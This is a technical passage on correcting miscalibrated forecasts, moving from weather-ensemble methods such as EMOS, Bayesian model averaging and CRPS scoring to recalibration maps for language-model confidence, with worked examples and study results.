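Suppose an ensemble has five members, sorted from coldest to warmest. The observed temperature can fall below all of them, above all of them, or into one of the four gaps between them. If the observation and the members behave like draws from the same distribution, all six positions are equally likely. A rank histogram counts how often each position occurs. A flat histogram suggests calibration, a slope suggests bias, and a U shape means the observation falls outside the ensemble too often.

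Raftery and colleagues examined a five-member ensemble that the University of Washington ran for the Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000. The range of its forecasts should have contained 66.7 percent of the observations, but it contained 54 percent of the sea-level pressures and only 29 percent of the temperatures.

A U shape doesn't prove that the spread is too small. A model that is too warm at half the stations and too cold at the other half also fills both ends of the histogram. Forecasters can check by removing the average error at each place and comparing the spread directly with the errors that remain. If the observation and $m$ members are independent draws from a distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the ensemble variance is $\sigma^2$ on average, and the squared error of the ensemble mean is on average

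$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right).$$

With 50 members the two should be almost equal. *Post-Processing of Ensemble Forecasts* (Stockdale, 2024), a lecture for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), notes that they match much better high in the atmosphere than near the ground, where people need the forecast.

An ensemble's spread can help predict its error even when the spread is too small overall. In the Washington ensemble, the correlation between a day's average spread and its average error was 0.42 for pressure and 0.18 for temperature. The pressure forecasts were too confident overall, but their spread tended to be larger on days with larger errors. Similarly, a language model can be overconfident and still tend to have higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

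### Correcting the mean and the spread

Model output statistics, which Glahn and Lowry described in 1972, is a regression of the observed weather on the model's output. An older technique derived its equations from observations alone, so it could not correct the model's errors. In the simplest form of model output statistics, the corrected temperature is $a+bx$, where $x$ is the model's temperature and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to past pairs of forecasts and observations. If the model is always one degree too warm at a station, the regression gives $a=-1$ and $b=1$.

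The regression also gives a measure of uncertainty, the typical size of its past errors, but this is the same every day. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, proposed in 2005 to let it vary with the ensemble. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) forecasts a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In the version that uses only the ensemble mean $\bar x$ and the ensemble variance $S^2$, the forecast is

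$$\mathcal N\left(a+b\,\bar x,\; c+d\,S^2\right).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ correct the bias, as before. The constant $c$ adds uncertainty that the ensemble misses every day, and $d$ sets how strongly the forecast responds to the ensemble's spread. The original version gives each member its own weight in the mean, which makes sense when members come from different sources. This was the case in Washington, where using only the unweighted mean made the scores up to 7 percent worse. When the members are interchangeable, as repeated samples from one language model would be, they all get the same weight.

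Suppose an ensemble has a mean of 20 °C and a variance of 1, and past data gave $a=-1$, $b=1$, $c=1.5$ and $d=2$. The corrected mean is −1 + 20 = 19 °C, and the corrected variance is 1.5 + 2 × 1 = 3.5, a standard deviation of about 1.9 degrees. A bell curve fitted to the raw ensemble would put 90 percent of the probability between 18.4 and 21.6 °C, while the corrected forecast puts it between 15.9 and 22.1 °C. On a day with the same mean but an ensemble variance of 4, the corrected variance would be 9.5.

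The fitted value of $d$ also shows whether the spread is useful. Stockdale explains that $c$ is close to 0 and $d$ close to 1 when spread and error are closely related, and that $d$ is close to 0 when they are not. Gneiting and colleagues give an example from Hope Airport in British Columbia in May 2000. The five members covered a range of 13.1 millibars, but the correlation between spread and error over the preceding 40 days of data was only 0.11, so the fit set $d$ to zero. The corrected interval, with the same nominal coverage of two thirds, was only 4.6 millibars wide and contained the observed pressure. EMOS made the interval narrower than the ensemble's own range in about 28 percent of the pressure forecasts.

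### A score for whole distributions

To choose the four coefficients, forecasters need a score for a whole distribution. The Brier score handles only yes-or-no events, such as whether the temperature stays at or below 18 °C. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. If $F(t)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most $t$, and the observed temperature is $y$, then

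$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(t)-\mathbf 1\{t\ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dt,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1\{t\ge y\}$ is 1 if the temperature did stay at or below $t$ and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The score has the unit of the forecast quantity, here degrees, and for a forecast that consists of a single number it equals the absolute error. Like the Brier score, it is proper.

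For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the integral has an exact solution. With $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$, and with $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ for the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution, it is

$$\sigma\left[z\bigl(2\Phi(z)-1\bigr)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right].$$

Applied to the worked case, it gives these scores for two possible outcomes.

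| Forecast | CRPS if 17 °C occurs | CRPS if 20 °C occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Single value, 20 °C | 3.00 | 0 |
| Raw ensemble (mean 20, variance 1) | 2.44 | 0.23 |
| Corrected forecast (mean 19, variance 3.5) | 1.22 | 0.65 |

The corrected forecast scores worse than the raw ensemble when the ensemble happens to be right, and much better when the ensemble is badly wrong. If temperatures follow the corrected distribution, the corrected forecast scores 1.06 on average and the raw ensemble 1.31.

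Gneiting and colleagues used numerical optimisation to find the coefficients with the lowest average CRPS over the training data. They also tried the logarithmic score, which penalises large errors much more heavily. For a normal forecast distribution, its penalty grows with the square of the standardised error, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to the error. Fitting with the logarithmic score therefore produced wider forecasts, which reduced the penalty from a few extreme errors. Its temperature intervals contained 72.7 percent of the observations and the narrower CRPS intervals contained 68.6 percent, against a target of 66.7 percent.

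ECMWF uses the CRPS for its headline scores of ensemble temperature and precipitation forecasts. When it tested several correction methods on forecasts for individual stations, EMOS gave the best results for every weather variable.

### Weighting the members

A single bell curve is a poor summary when the members fall into two camps. Bayesian model averaging, the method of Raftery and colleagues, first corrects the bias of each member's forecast $f_k$ and places a separate bell curve $g_k$ around the result. The forecast is a weighted average of the curves,

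$$p(y\mid f_1,\dots,f_K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,g_k(y\mid f_k),$$

where $w_k$ is the probability that member $k$ is the best of the ensemble, judging by the training period.

Nobody directly observes which member is best, so the fit alternates between two steps. The first step computes the probability that each member was best on each past day, starting from a guess at the weights and the width of the curves. The second step re-estimates the weights and width from those probabilities. Both steps repeat until the values settle. Raftery and colleagues then adjusted the width to minimize the CRPS.

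For one June day in Packwood, Washington, two of the five ensemble members predicted about 11 °C and the other three predicted between 17 and 18.5 °C. The method produced a distribution with two peaks, placing 46 percent of the weight on the colder group and 54 percent on the warmer one. The observed temperature was 19.5 °C, above every member's forecast but inside the method's 90 percent interval. A single bell curve with the same mean would have peaked near 15 °C, a temperature no member predicted.

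The weights also reflect redundancy among members. The member with the third-smallest average error received a weight of only 0.03 because its forecasts had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with those of two better members and so added little information. Two less accurate members received more weight because their forecasts were less like the rest.

Raftery and colleagues also use the method to explain how an ensemble's spread can be related to its errors and still be too small. The variance of the combined forecast is the sum of two parts:

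$$\text{total variance}=\text{variance between members}+\text{variance around each member}.$$

The raw ensemble shows only the first part, which varies from day to day and so is related to the size of the errors. With both parts included, the intervals designed to contain 66.7 percent of Washington temperatures contained 66.9 percent and were about twice as wide as the raw ensemble's range. The 90 percent intervals contained 90 percent of the temperatures and were a third as wide as those from past climate alone.

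Adding the two parts can also make the combined forecast too wide. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* (Kirkwood, Economou and colleagues, 2020) combines road temperature forecasts from several models after calibrating each one separately. Suppose two calibrated forecasts have means of 18 and 22 °C and a variance of 4 each. Averaging their distributions with equal weights gives a variance of 8, 4 from within the forecasts and 4 from the difference between their means, although 4 was already right for each forecast. Kirkwood and colleagues instead averaged the forecasts' quantiles (their medians, their 90th percentiles and so on), which avoids the extra width. Raftery and colleagues largely avoid the problem because they fit the width of the curves together with the weights. In their simulation of an ensemble that was calibrated from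 the start, the 90 percent intervals contained 91.7 percent of the outcomes.

### Distributions without a bell curve

EMOS and Bayesian model averaging both require the forecaster to choose a family of probability distributions. The normal distribution suits temperature but not rainfall or wind speed, which cannot be negative. Isotonic distributional regression, which Henzi and colleagues proposed in 2019, does not require this choice. It assumes only that a higher forecast does not increase the chance of the outcome falling below any given value.

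The method uses isotonic regression, the same step-function fit that CORP uses for reliability diagrams. Suppose forecasts of 14, 16, 18, 20 and 22 °C preceded temperatures of 13, 17, 15, 18 and 21 °C. With a threshold of 16 °C, temperatures at or below it count as 1 and higher ones as 0, which gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. The second and third values are in the wrong order because the higher forecast preceded the lower temperature. The fit replaces both with their average, giving 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0. A new forecast of 17 °C falls between those two forecasts, so it gives a 50 percent chance of 16 °C or less. Repeating the fit at every threshold gives the whole distribution.

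EasyUQ applies the method to a model that produces only one number, so it needs no ensemble. *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* (Trotta, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Bülte and colleagues on Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model. For at least the first few days ahead, the corrected forecasts were about as accurate as ECMWF's raw ensemble, or better. A neural network that could use additional information had no significant advantage over EasyUQ. The isotonic method is weak at the extremes because it builds its distributions from past outcomes, so it gives no probability to a temperature higher than any in the training data.

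### A comparison on Hungarian forecasts

In *Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods*, Baran, Horányi and Nemoda (2013) tested the two methods on the Hungarian weather service's 11-member ensemble. They used 42-hour temperature forecasts for ten cities, fitted the corrections to the preceding 35 days, and evaluated them on forecasts from May 2012 to March 2013. The range of a calibrated 11-member ensemble should contain ten twelfths of the observations, or 83.3 percent.

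| Method | CRPS (°C) | Average error of the median (°C) | Average interval width (°C) | Observations inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.228 | 1.567 | 3.98 | 60.5% |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.080 | 1.508 | 5.14 | 83.3% |
| EMOS | 1.067 | 1.474 | 5.61 | 86.1% |

EMOS lowered the CRPS by 13 percent and Bayesian model averaging by 12 percent. The average error of the median fell by only 6 and 4 percent, respectively, so much of the gain must have come from better estimates of uncertainty. Despite the better score of EMOS, Baran and colleagues preferred Bayesian model averaging overall because it was better calibrated and had narrower intervals, while those from EMOS were too wide. Correcting the ensemble at all mattered far more than the choice of method, since the two methods differed by 0.013 in CRPS and each improved on the raw ensemble by about 0.15 or more.

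### What the corrections need

These methods work under favourable conditions. A weather service can compare every forecast with the weather that followed, usually within days, and nobody has to judge whether the forecast was right. The service can therefore refit its correction every day and fit separate corrections for each place and each lead time, the interval between a forecast and the weather it predicts.

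Schuhen, Thorarinsdottir and Lenkoski (2019), in *Rapid adjustment and post-processing of temperature forecast trajectories*, used EMOS to correct temperature forecasts for 150 sites in Britain and Ireland. They fitted it to the last 40 days of data, separately for each site, each of the four daily model runs and each hour ahead. Over more than 11 million forecasts, the correction reduced the CRPS from 0.718 to 0.555 °C for the first 12 hours and from 0.792 to 0.636 °C for hours 25 to 36. The corrected forecasts for hours 25 to 36 were therefore better than the raw forecasts for the first 12 hours. Pooling data from different sites gave much worse results.

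The training period needs to be long enough that the coefficients don't fit noise, but short enough that they don't describe last season's errors. Gneiting and colleagues compared periods of 19 to 62 days for pressure forecasts and found the best results between 30 and 45. Shorter periods produced underdispersed forecasts, so a correction fitted to too little data can bring back the overconfidence it was meant to remove.

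A correction also applies only to the model that produced the training data, and weather services change their models often. An earlier study by Baran and colleagues found that Bayesian model averaging worked best on the Hungarian ensemble without bias correction. After the service changed its system, the raw ensemble's range contained about 60 percent of the observations instead of 46 percent, but the forecasts now had a slight bias, and the version with a linear bias correction worked best.

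Services solve this problem with reforecasts, in which they run the current model from the starting conditions of past dates. The outcomes are already known, so services can have years of training data for a new model before it issues its first forecast. Stockdale reports that ECMWF was rerunning 11 members for two dates a week in 2024, and his example covers 20 past years. At that rate, a five-week season yields 200 forecasts for each station, compared with 35 from the latest five weeks of daily forecasts. Reforecasts take much more computation, and in 2005 Gneiting and colleagues considered the amount prohibitive in many cases.

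### Correcting AI weather models

AI weather models learn from records of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, though some do both. Trotta and colleagues tested whether the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's correction system, built for physical models, also works on AI models. They applied it, without changing any settings, to ECMWF's AI model AIFS and to two of ECMWF's physical forecasts. The system corrects bias at each grid point and lead time using data from the previous 30 days. It then replaces each forecast probability of exceeding a threshold with how often the threshold was exceeded after past forecasts with similar probabilities, much as a recalibration map adjusts a language model's confidence.

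At 569 weather stations, over about 16 weeks in 2024, the correction improved the AI forecasts about as much as the physical ones. In some cases a corrected forecast was as accurate as an uncorrected forecast with a lead time several days shorter. Adding the AI model to a blend of the two physical forecasts improved the blend, even where the AI model was not the most accurate of the three. The correction needs only pairs of forecasts and outcomes, so it works the same way however the forecasts were made.

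A very simple correction may not improve calibration. In *Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting*, Kurki, Cabrera and Karanko (2025) tried to correct an overconfident neural network that predicts rain up to four hours ahead. They first used temperature scaling, which divides all the network's logits by a single fitted number, but the calibration error, averaged over several amounts of rain, went from 0.079 to 0.080. They then trained a second, small network to detect likely mistakes and made the probabilities less extreme only in those cases. This reduced the error to 0.060 and hardly changed the quality of the rain forecasts. Applying the same correction to every forecast evidently did not suit a network whose overconfidence differed from case to case.

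### Extremes

A correction that minimises an average score depends mostly on ordinary weather, because most of the training data is ordinary. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) tested global ensemble forecasts of temperature and precipitation from 2022 to 2024. The ensembles came from two AI models, GenCast and AIFS-ENS, and from NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning. They were mostly too narrow, and their 90 percent intervals for five days ahead missed the outcome even more often when it was above the 95th percentile for the place and date.

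EMOS generally improved the overall calibration. Asch and colleagues got closer to the target with online conformal prediction, which adds a margin to both ends of each interval and adjusts it after every outcome. For a 90 percent interval, a miss increases the margin by 0.9 times a chosen step size, and a hit reduces it by 0.1 times that step size. One miss therefore balances nine hits, and in the long run the intervals contain about 90 percent of outcomes, however the weather is distributed. This guarantee applies to the average over all days and not to extreme days alone. The intervals improved for extreme temperatures but still missed too often, and they hardly improved for extreme precipitation.

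These results probably overstate the fault, because the test selects days by their outcome. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can miss more often on days chosen because something unusual happened. For example, a forecaster could give the same interval every day, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of past climate. In a stable climate, that interval would contain 90 percent of all outcomes, as it should, but none of those above the 95th percentile.

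*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) uses a fairer test. It compares how often the wind exceeds a threshold with the average forecast probability that it will, and then checks whether the forecasts give the right distribution of speeds above the threshold. The paper applies this test to three-day wind forecasts at 124 weather stations, most in Britain. The threshold is 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5 percent of the training observations exceeded.

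EMOS passed the usual calibration check but failed this one because it gave too much probability to very high winds. More flexible methods did not solve the problem. Wessel and colleagues trained the same neural network 100 times from different random starting points. Some versions were reasonably calibrated for high winds and others were badly miscalibrated, but a user could not have identified which from the average figures, because all 100 had similar scores and good overall calibration.

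Wessel and colleagues then changed the training objective. Adding a penalty for miscalibration at high winds reduced that miscalibration in EMOS by 65 percent, but overall miscalibration, which had been small, nearly tripled, and the CRPS became 5 percent worse. A gentler change, giving extra weight to the part of the CRPS above the threshold, reduced miscalibration at high winds by 45 percent, while overall miscalibration rose by 14 percent and the CRPS became 0.1 percent worse.

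## The view that a fitted curve is enough

Preference fine-tuning may have changed only the scale of a model's confidence. On this view, the pretrained model gave reasonable probabilities and tuning pushed them towards 0 and 1, but answers with higher confidence are still more likely to be right. A developer then needs only a recalibration map, a function that turns each raw confidence into a corrected one. The developer fits the map using answers marked right or wrong, without changing the model or its answers.

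The theory of RLHF includes a case in which this would work perfectly. The ideal tuned model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward $r$. Suppose the reward rises in step with the log probability that the starting model already gave the answer, so that $r=c\log\pi_0$ for some positive constant $c$. Then

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}=\pi_0(y\mid x)^{1+c/\beta}.$$

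Raising probabilities to a power above 1 and renormalizing makes them more extreme but keeps their order, and the inverse power restores them exactly. With a power of 2.5, a confidence of 0.76 between two options becomes 0.95. Real rewards also depend on other features, such as confident wording. When these features are unrelated to correctness, tuning can make the model more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one, and rescaling the probabilities will not reverse that.

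### One temperature for three tests

The early evidence comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. They mainly studied pretrained models, and found that the largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. As a quick experiment, they also tested models they had tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These looked very miscalibrated, but dividing their logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests.

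The same temperature worked on every test, which suggests that tuning had stretched the scale in much the same way across them. Fitting a separate temperature to each test would have shown only that each curve can be fitted. Similarly, earlier work at Anthropic had found that RLHF models scored much like an untuned model at a lower temperature on a test of gender bias.

Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways a temperature cannot fix. Post-training has become longer since then. In Tülu 3, for instance, the reinforcement learning that follows DPO widened the first-token margin further. A temperature could bring the average margin back down, but the average does not show whether the answers kept their order.

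### Temperature scaling

If a model gives its options the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, temperature scaling replaces them with

$$q_k=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{p_1^{1/T}+\dots+p_K^{1/T}}.$$

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this is the same as dividing the logits by $T$, so a developer who has only the probabilities can use it too. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution and temperatures below 1 sharpen it. Many chatbot interfaces let users set a temperature to make the text more or less random. Recalibration uses the same formula but changes only the reported confidence.

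A confidence of 0.95 between two options means odds of 19 to 1. A temperature of 2.5 changes the odds to $19^{0.4}$, or about 3.25 to 1, which is a confidence of 0.76. If there are four options and the other three share the remaining 0.05 equally, the same temperature lowers 0.95 to 0.63. The correction therefore depends on all the probabilities, not just the highest one.

To find $T$, the developer minimises the logarithmic score on the labelled answers. Mattei and Loureiro show that the score is a convex function of $1/T$, so a simple search finds the minimum. At the minimum, the average penalty implied by the model's own probabilities equals the average penalty it receives. The method fails when the labelled set contains no errors, because lowering the temperature then always improves the score, and the fit makes the model certain of every answer. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding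 temperatures below 1 or smoothing the fit slightly.

Temperature scaling never changes which option comes first, and among maps that are linear in the logits it is the only one with this property. That protects accuracy, but it also limits the repair. In the 100-answer example, the answers at 0.9 were right 75 percent of the time and those at 0.6 only 25 percent of the time. If "right" and "wrong" count as the two options, the best temperature is about 2.4, and it turns 0.9 into 0.71 and 0.6 into 0.54. The first value is nearly correct. The second is far too high, because flattening moves 0.6 towards 0.5 and never past it. The ECE falls from 0.23 to 0.14 and no further repair is possible with this score and this map. (With four options, the top answer's confidence could fall further, but never below 0.25.)

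Another way to choose the temperature is to match the average confidence to the accuracy. In the example, this takes a temperature of about 7.4, which gives confidences of 0.57 for the first group and 0.51 for the second. The average is right, but the first group's confidence is now too low by 0.18 and the second's is still too high by 0.26.

### Adding an intercept

Platt scaling can repair both groups. It fits a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$ on the logit of the confidence:

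$$q=\sigma\left(a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right).$$

With a slope of about 1.23 and an intercept of about −1.60, the confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and the confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.25. The slope is above 1, so the map stretches the scale, and the negative intercept shifts every confidence down, which a temperature cannot do. The fit is perfect because two parameters can always match two groups, and new answers might behave differently.

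John Platt proposed the method in 1999 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose raw scores are not probabilities. Some software applies it to the probability instead of the logit, as $\sigma(ap+b)$. This version can make a calibrated forecast worse, because no choice of $a$ and $b$ returns every $p$ unchanged. In the logit version, $a=1$ and $b=0$ return every $p$ unchanged. Two studies that report results for "Platt scaling" may therefore have tested different maps.

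Beta calibration adds a third parameter:

$$q=\sigma\bigl(a\log p-b\log(1-p)+c\bigr).$$

When $a=b$, this is Platt scaling. Separate values let the map correct one end of the confidence scale more than the other. With $a=1$, $b=0.5$ and $c=0$, a confidence of 0.95 falls to 0.81 while 0.05 stays at 0.05. Platt scaling without an intercept can lower 0.95 to 0.81 only if it also raises 0.05 to 0.19. Separate values could therefore suit a model that is overconfident only when it is nearly certain.

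*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared the maps on 21 classifiers for tabular data. Beta calibration lowered the logarithmic score by 13.7 percent on average and improved it in 67 percent of cases. Platt scaling lowered it by 9.75 percent but improved it in only half of the cases, and isotonic regression made it slightly worse on average. The strongest classifiers rarely improved and sometimes got worse. Reserving labels to fit the map may have caused part of the harm, because it left fewer labels to train the classifier. This problem does not arise with a language model that is already trained.

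### Maps made of steps

Histogram binning sorts the labelled answers into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the share of correct answers in its bin. It makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. Isotonic regression fits the bin boundaries as well as their values, and requires that the values never fall as confidence rises.

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm is the usual way to compute an isotonic fit. It starts with one block per answer and merges neighbouring blocks whenever the left block has a higher average than the right. Suppose eight answers, sorted from lowest to highest confidence, have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1.

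| Step | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Merge 3rd and 4th | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Merge 6th and 7th | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Merge 5th with 6th and 7th | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The third merge is necessary because the second leaves the fifth answer, at 1, higher than the block to its right, at 0.5. After the third merge, the values never fall from left to right, so the algorithm stops.

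Histogram binning with four bins of two answers each would give probabilities of 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The two most confident answers would get a lower value than the two before them, probably because of noise. Isotonic regression prevents this, but it is weak at the ends of the range. Here it assigns a probability of 0 to the two least confident answers and 1 to the most confident, based on three cases. If a later answer assigned a probability of 1 turned out wrong, its logarithmic penalty would be infinite.

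### How many labels each map needs

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured how many labels each map needs. Their model, Laya, reads a text and gives a probability to each option on a list, such as the possible categories of a support request. It is not a preference-tuned language model. They sorted 1,065 synthetic questions into four groups by type and number of options, fitted a separate map for each group, and averaged the ECE over the groups. Before recalibration, this average was 0.143. The third column of the table gives the number of labels per group that a map needed to bring the average below 65 percent of that value.

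| Map | Parameters | Labels needed per group | ECE on the fitting data | ECE on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 10 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 20 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Histogram binning | up to 8 | 40 | 0.000 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic regression | set by the data | 80 | 0.000 | 0.074 |

The two step maps have zero error on their own fitting data because each step equals the observed share of right answers there. On held-out data they did no better than temperature scaling. Temperature scaling improved little after the first few dozen labels, and Platt scaling overtook it at 40 labels per group. But Platt scaling failed in one small group, where a threshold on confidence nearly separated right from wrong answers. A standard fitting routine produced a slope of almost 80,000 there, and Khan and Misri had to limit the size of the routine's steps.

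Using a single temperature of 2.43 for all four groups raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. The model was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with 12 options, which needed a temperature of 4.2, and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five, which needed 0.75. Weather services fit separate corrections for each station for the same reason.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of maps in nearly 2,000 experiments on images and tabular data. It ranked the maps by how much each improved a proper score, which also reflects any damage to discrimination. Smooth maps generally beat those based on bins, because the steps in binned maps pick up noise from small labelled sets. None of the experiments used a language model, but this problem is not specific to any kind of model.

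The number of errors among the labelled answers matters as well as the number of labels, because errors provide most of the information about overconfidence. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) fitted maps for five language models on three sets of school mathematics problems. Fifty labelled answers were often enough to lower the ECE substantially, and the hardest set needed fewer than the easier ones. On an easy set, a small random sample contains mostly confident right answers. Qwen3-8B, for example, was right on 97.2 percent of the problems in one set. At that accuracy, about one in four random samples of 50 contains no errors, and temperature scaling fitted to such a sample would make the model completely certain. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing the answers to label so that they include more errors. The developer would then have to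 correct for this selection, because the sample would make the model look less accurate than it is.

### Results on matched data

The fairest test of this view applies the map to the same model and the same kind of question it was fitted on. Ma and colleagues ran such a test, using the average probability of the tokens in the final answer as the confidence. The table gives their results for the hardest set, where they used 919 answers for fitting and 400 for testing.

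| Model | Share right | Raw ECE | Fitted temperature | ECE after temperature | ECE after isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 0.622 | 2.37 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26% | 0.725 | 2.27 | 0.105 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 32% | 0.637 | 2.15 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 0.190 | 3.62 | 0.114 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 0.298 | 4.48 | 0.131 | 0.077 |

Across the three sets, isotonic regression lowered the ECE in all 15 pairs of model and set, by 38 to 96 percent. Temperature scaling lowered it by 20 to 85 percent, and by less than isotonic regression in every pair. The fitted temperatures ranged from 1.67 to 4.48, and each model's highest was on the hardest set. So the single temperature that Kadavath and colleagues found does not look like a general property of tuned models.

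Qwen3-8B's raw ECE of 0.190 equals its error rate, so its confidence was practically 1 on every problem. A fitted curve that receives nearly the same input each time can do little more than return the model's average accuracy, so the low ECE afterwards does not show that the confidence has become useful.

Ma and colleagues also asked each model whether its answer was true, and used the probability of "True" as the confidence. For this signal, they compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling rather than temperature scaling. The two performed about equally, with Platt scaling giving the lower ECE in eight of the 15 combinations and isotonic regression in six. This suggests that much of isotonic regression's advantage over temperature scaling comes from its ability to shift the scale, which Platt scaling also has, although the two comparisons use different signals. In one case isotonic regression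 made calibration worse, raising the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.055 to 0.076 despite more than 7,000 labelled answers.

Temperature scaling corrects stated confidence even less well. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two small tuned models answer factual questions with short answers, drawn from PopQA and NQOpen, and rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They fitted four maps on half of the answers and tested them on the other half.

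| ECE | Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen | Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.568 | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.176 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.302 | 0.304 | 0.245 | 0.021 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.057 | 0.078 |
| After histogram binning | 0.147 | 0.033 | 0.191 | 0.232 |

The limit at 0.5 probably explains the first three figures for temperature scaling. Judging by the paper's Brier scores, Llama 3.2 3B was right on about a fifth of the PopQA questions. A stated percentage comes without a list of alternatives, so temperature scaling can lower an inflated 0.9 to 0.5 at best. That is still about 0.3 above the model's accuracy, which is almost exactly the error that remained. On MMLU, where the model was right more often, temperature scaling worked as well as Platt scaling.

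The step maps' results are harder to explain. Half of PopQA is about 7,000 questions, which should be enough for a histogram to reproduce the observed frequencies closely. Instead it left an ECE of 0.147, and on MMLU it made calibration worse. The implementation may have handled ties badly, and there are many because stated confidences take only a few round values. These results are therefore weak evidence against step maps. Platt scaling's ECE of 0.008 also calls for caution, because the comparison reports only ECE, and a map that gave almost every answer the base rate would score just as well.

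Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) report more than the ECE in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*. They asked language models for the probability of real events, using questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. They fitted the maps on 1,917 questions settled between April and July 2025 and tested them on 1,614 settled between August 2025 and January 2026. This test is somewhat harder than a random split because the maps had to work on later events, but the questions came from the same two sites.

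Platt scaling lowered Claude Sonnet 4's ECE from 0.104 to 0.034, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.038. Both methods lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129 and left the AUROC at 0.72. The improvement therefore came only from rescaling the probabilities, as this view predicts. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B had raw ECEs between 0.111 and 0.164. Platt scaling lowered these to between 0.051 and 0.094, and isotonic regression to between 0.040 and 0.054. Dai and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the probability rather than its logit, which may be why it did less well than isotonic regression for these three models.

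The average human forecast on the same questions had a Brier score of 0.061. Recalibration closed a fifth of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4's score and that one. With an ECE of 0.034, the model had little miscalibration left to remove, so most of the remaining gap must come from it being worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

### What meteorology shares

Weather forecasters would recognize much of this toolkit. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's system, which replaces a forecast probability with the frequency observed after similar forecasts, uses the same idea as histogram binning. Isotonic regression underlies both the CORP reliability diagram and isotonic distributional regression. Platt scaling is a logistic regression with one input, and forecasters have long used logistic regression for yes-or-no events such as rain. Its slope and intercept adjust the logit in the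 same way that the two coefficients of model output statistics adjust a temperature forecast.

Even Bayesian model averaging has a counterpart among the recalibration maps. Guo and colleagues describe Bayesian binning into quantiles, which fits many histograms with different bins and averages their corrected values, weighting each histogram by how well it explains the labelled answers. The weather method instead averages over the members of an ensemble.

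Temperature scaling and beta calibration originated outside meteorology, the latter in machine learning research. Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling back to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same single number, $1/T$, to test whether probabilities were calibrated. A fitted value below 1 meant, in his words, that the probabilities "vary too much". Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling a standard repair for neural networks in 2017, and it then spread to meteorology, where Kurki and colleagues found that it did not help their rain forecasts.

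The best weather corrections, such as EMOS, also use the ensemble's spread, so they can assign different amounts of uncertainty to two forecasts of 20 °C. Platt scaling, beta calibration and the step maps use only the model's confidence, so two answers at 0.95 get the same correction, even if the model repeats one of them in every sample and changes the other each time.

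## The view that confidence should come from other signals

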